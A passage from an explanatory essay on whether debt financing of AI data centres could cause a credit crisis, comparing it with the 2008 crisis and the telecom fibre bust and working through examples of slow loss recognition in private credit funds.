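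This is evidence against the most alarming version of the argument, that any large fall in AI shares quickly spreads to all credit. It is weaker evidence about a long slump, because no large AI tenant stopped paying rent that week, few loans fell due, and most private funds had no reason to revalue their loans before the end of the quarter. The shares also recovered before many borrowers would have needed to raise money.

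The order of events also differed from the 2008 crisis. In November shares fell first and the question was whether credit would follow, whereas in 2007 credit failed first and the stock market was slow to react. The S&P 500 reached a record in October 2007, two months after money market funds had stopped lending to conduits, so a few calm weeks in other markets would not have shown that the trouble was contained.

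The Bank warned that a more severe shock could lead investors to cut their borrowing in other markets, including government bonds. The November fall was apparently too small or too short to cause this.

### The telecommunications bust

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s fits many of the facts better than 2008 does. Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic, which then grew much more slowly than they expected. Spending on the build-out rose from about 0.5 percent of American GDP to 1.2 percent at its peak, by Sløk's figures. Most of the fibre lay unused for years, and the price of carrying data collapsed.

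Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, the largest American bankruptcy until then. Its debt had been rated investment grade until May. Its managers had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Equipment makers also lost money. Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing, much as chip makers now support theirs.

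Moody's counted about $160 billion of corporate bond defaults worldwide in 2002, a record at the time. If investors recovered 30 cents on the dollar, they lost about $112 billion, or 1 percent of that year's American GDP. Hepp's figure of $60–140 billion would be 0.2 to 0.5 percent of American GDP today.

The banking system survived the telecom bust easily. Only 11 insured American banks failed in 2002, compared with 140 in 2009. Big banks such as Citigroup and JPMorgan lost money on loans and later paid billions of dollars to settle claims over WorldCom's bonds, but they had enough capital to absorb these costs. Shareholders, bond funds, insurers and pension funds took most of the losses, and few of them had bought the bonds with overnight loans.

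The bust still hurt people outside finance. Aldasoro and colleagues find that growth slowed more after the dot-com boom than after any other boom they compare, even though the dot-com boom was fairly small. The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, which helped keep the recession mild, though high inflation would make such cuts harder now.

Lenders to AI data centres have some advantages over those who lent to telecommunications companies. Hyperscalers earn large profits from other businesses, and many data centres have a tenant before construction starts. But the Fed says investment may soon grow faster than it did in the 1990s, and AI equipment ages much faster than fibre. A company could leave fibre in the ground for ten years and then use it. Mallaby says AI chips sell for about half their original price after three years, so a chip that sits idle through a slump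 may never earn back its cost. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

Hepp notes that the fibre networks became indispensable even though many of the companies that first owned them failed. AI could likewise transform the economy even if some of the lenders who financed it are ruined.

The telecommunications bust is a better guide than 2008 to who would lose money on AI debt and how fast. AI debt resembles 2008 mainly in its guarantees, because a few large companies have promised to cover losses that appear to belong to others, as banks did for their conduits. Most of those companies are much richer than the banks were and do not depend on overnight funding. Oracle is the main exception, because it must keep borrowing to finish what it has promised to build.

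### Slow losses

If that is right, trouble would probably be undramatic. Hepp expects a series of failed refinancings, delayed projects, restructured loans and gradually falling valuations. Suppose a pension fund has 2 percent of its assets in AI credit funds and loses 30 percent of that investment over four years. It would lose 0.6 percent of its total assets, or 0.15 percent a year, and its members might never notice.

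Private credit has never faced a long recession at near its present size. The economist Viral Acharya warned in 2025 that it "has not yet been stress-tested" (Econbrowser's *Private Credit, AI, and Financial Stability* (2025)). The withdrawals from BDCs in 2026 were only a mild test, because most of the BDCs' borrowers were still making their loan payments.

Recognising losses slowly can also be unfair to investors who stay in a fund. If a fund values its loans at $1 billion when they are worth $800 million, investors who own a tenth of it and leave at the official value receive $100 million. The others are left with $700 million for stakes that the fund values at $900 million, or about 78 cents on the dollar instead of 80. The shortfall grows as more people leave, so those who stay longest lose the most.
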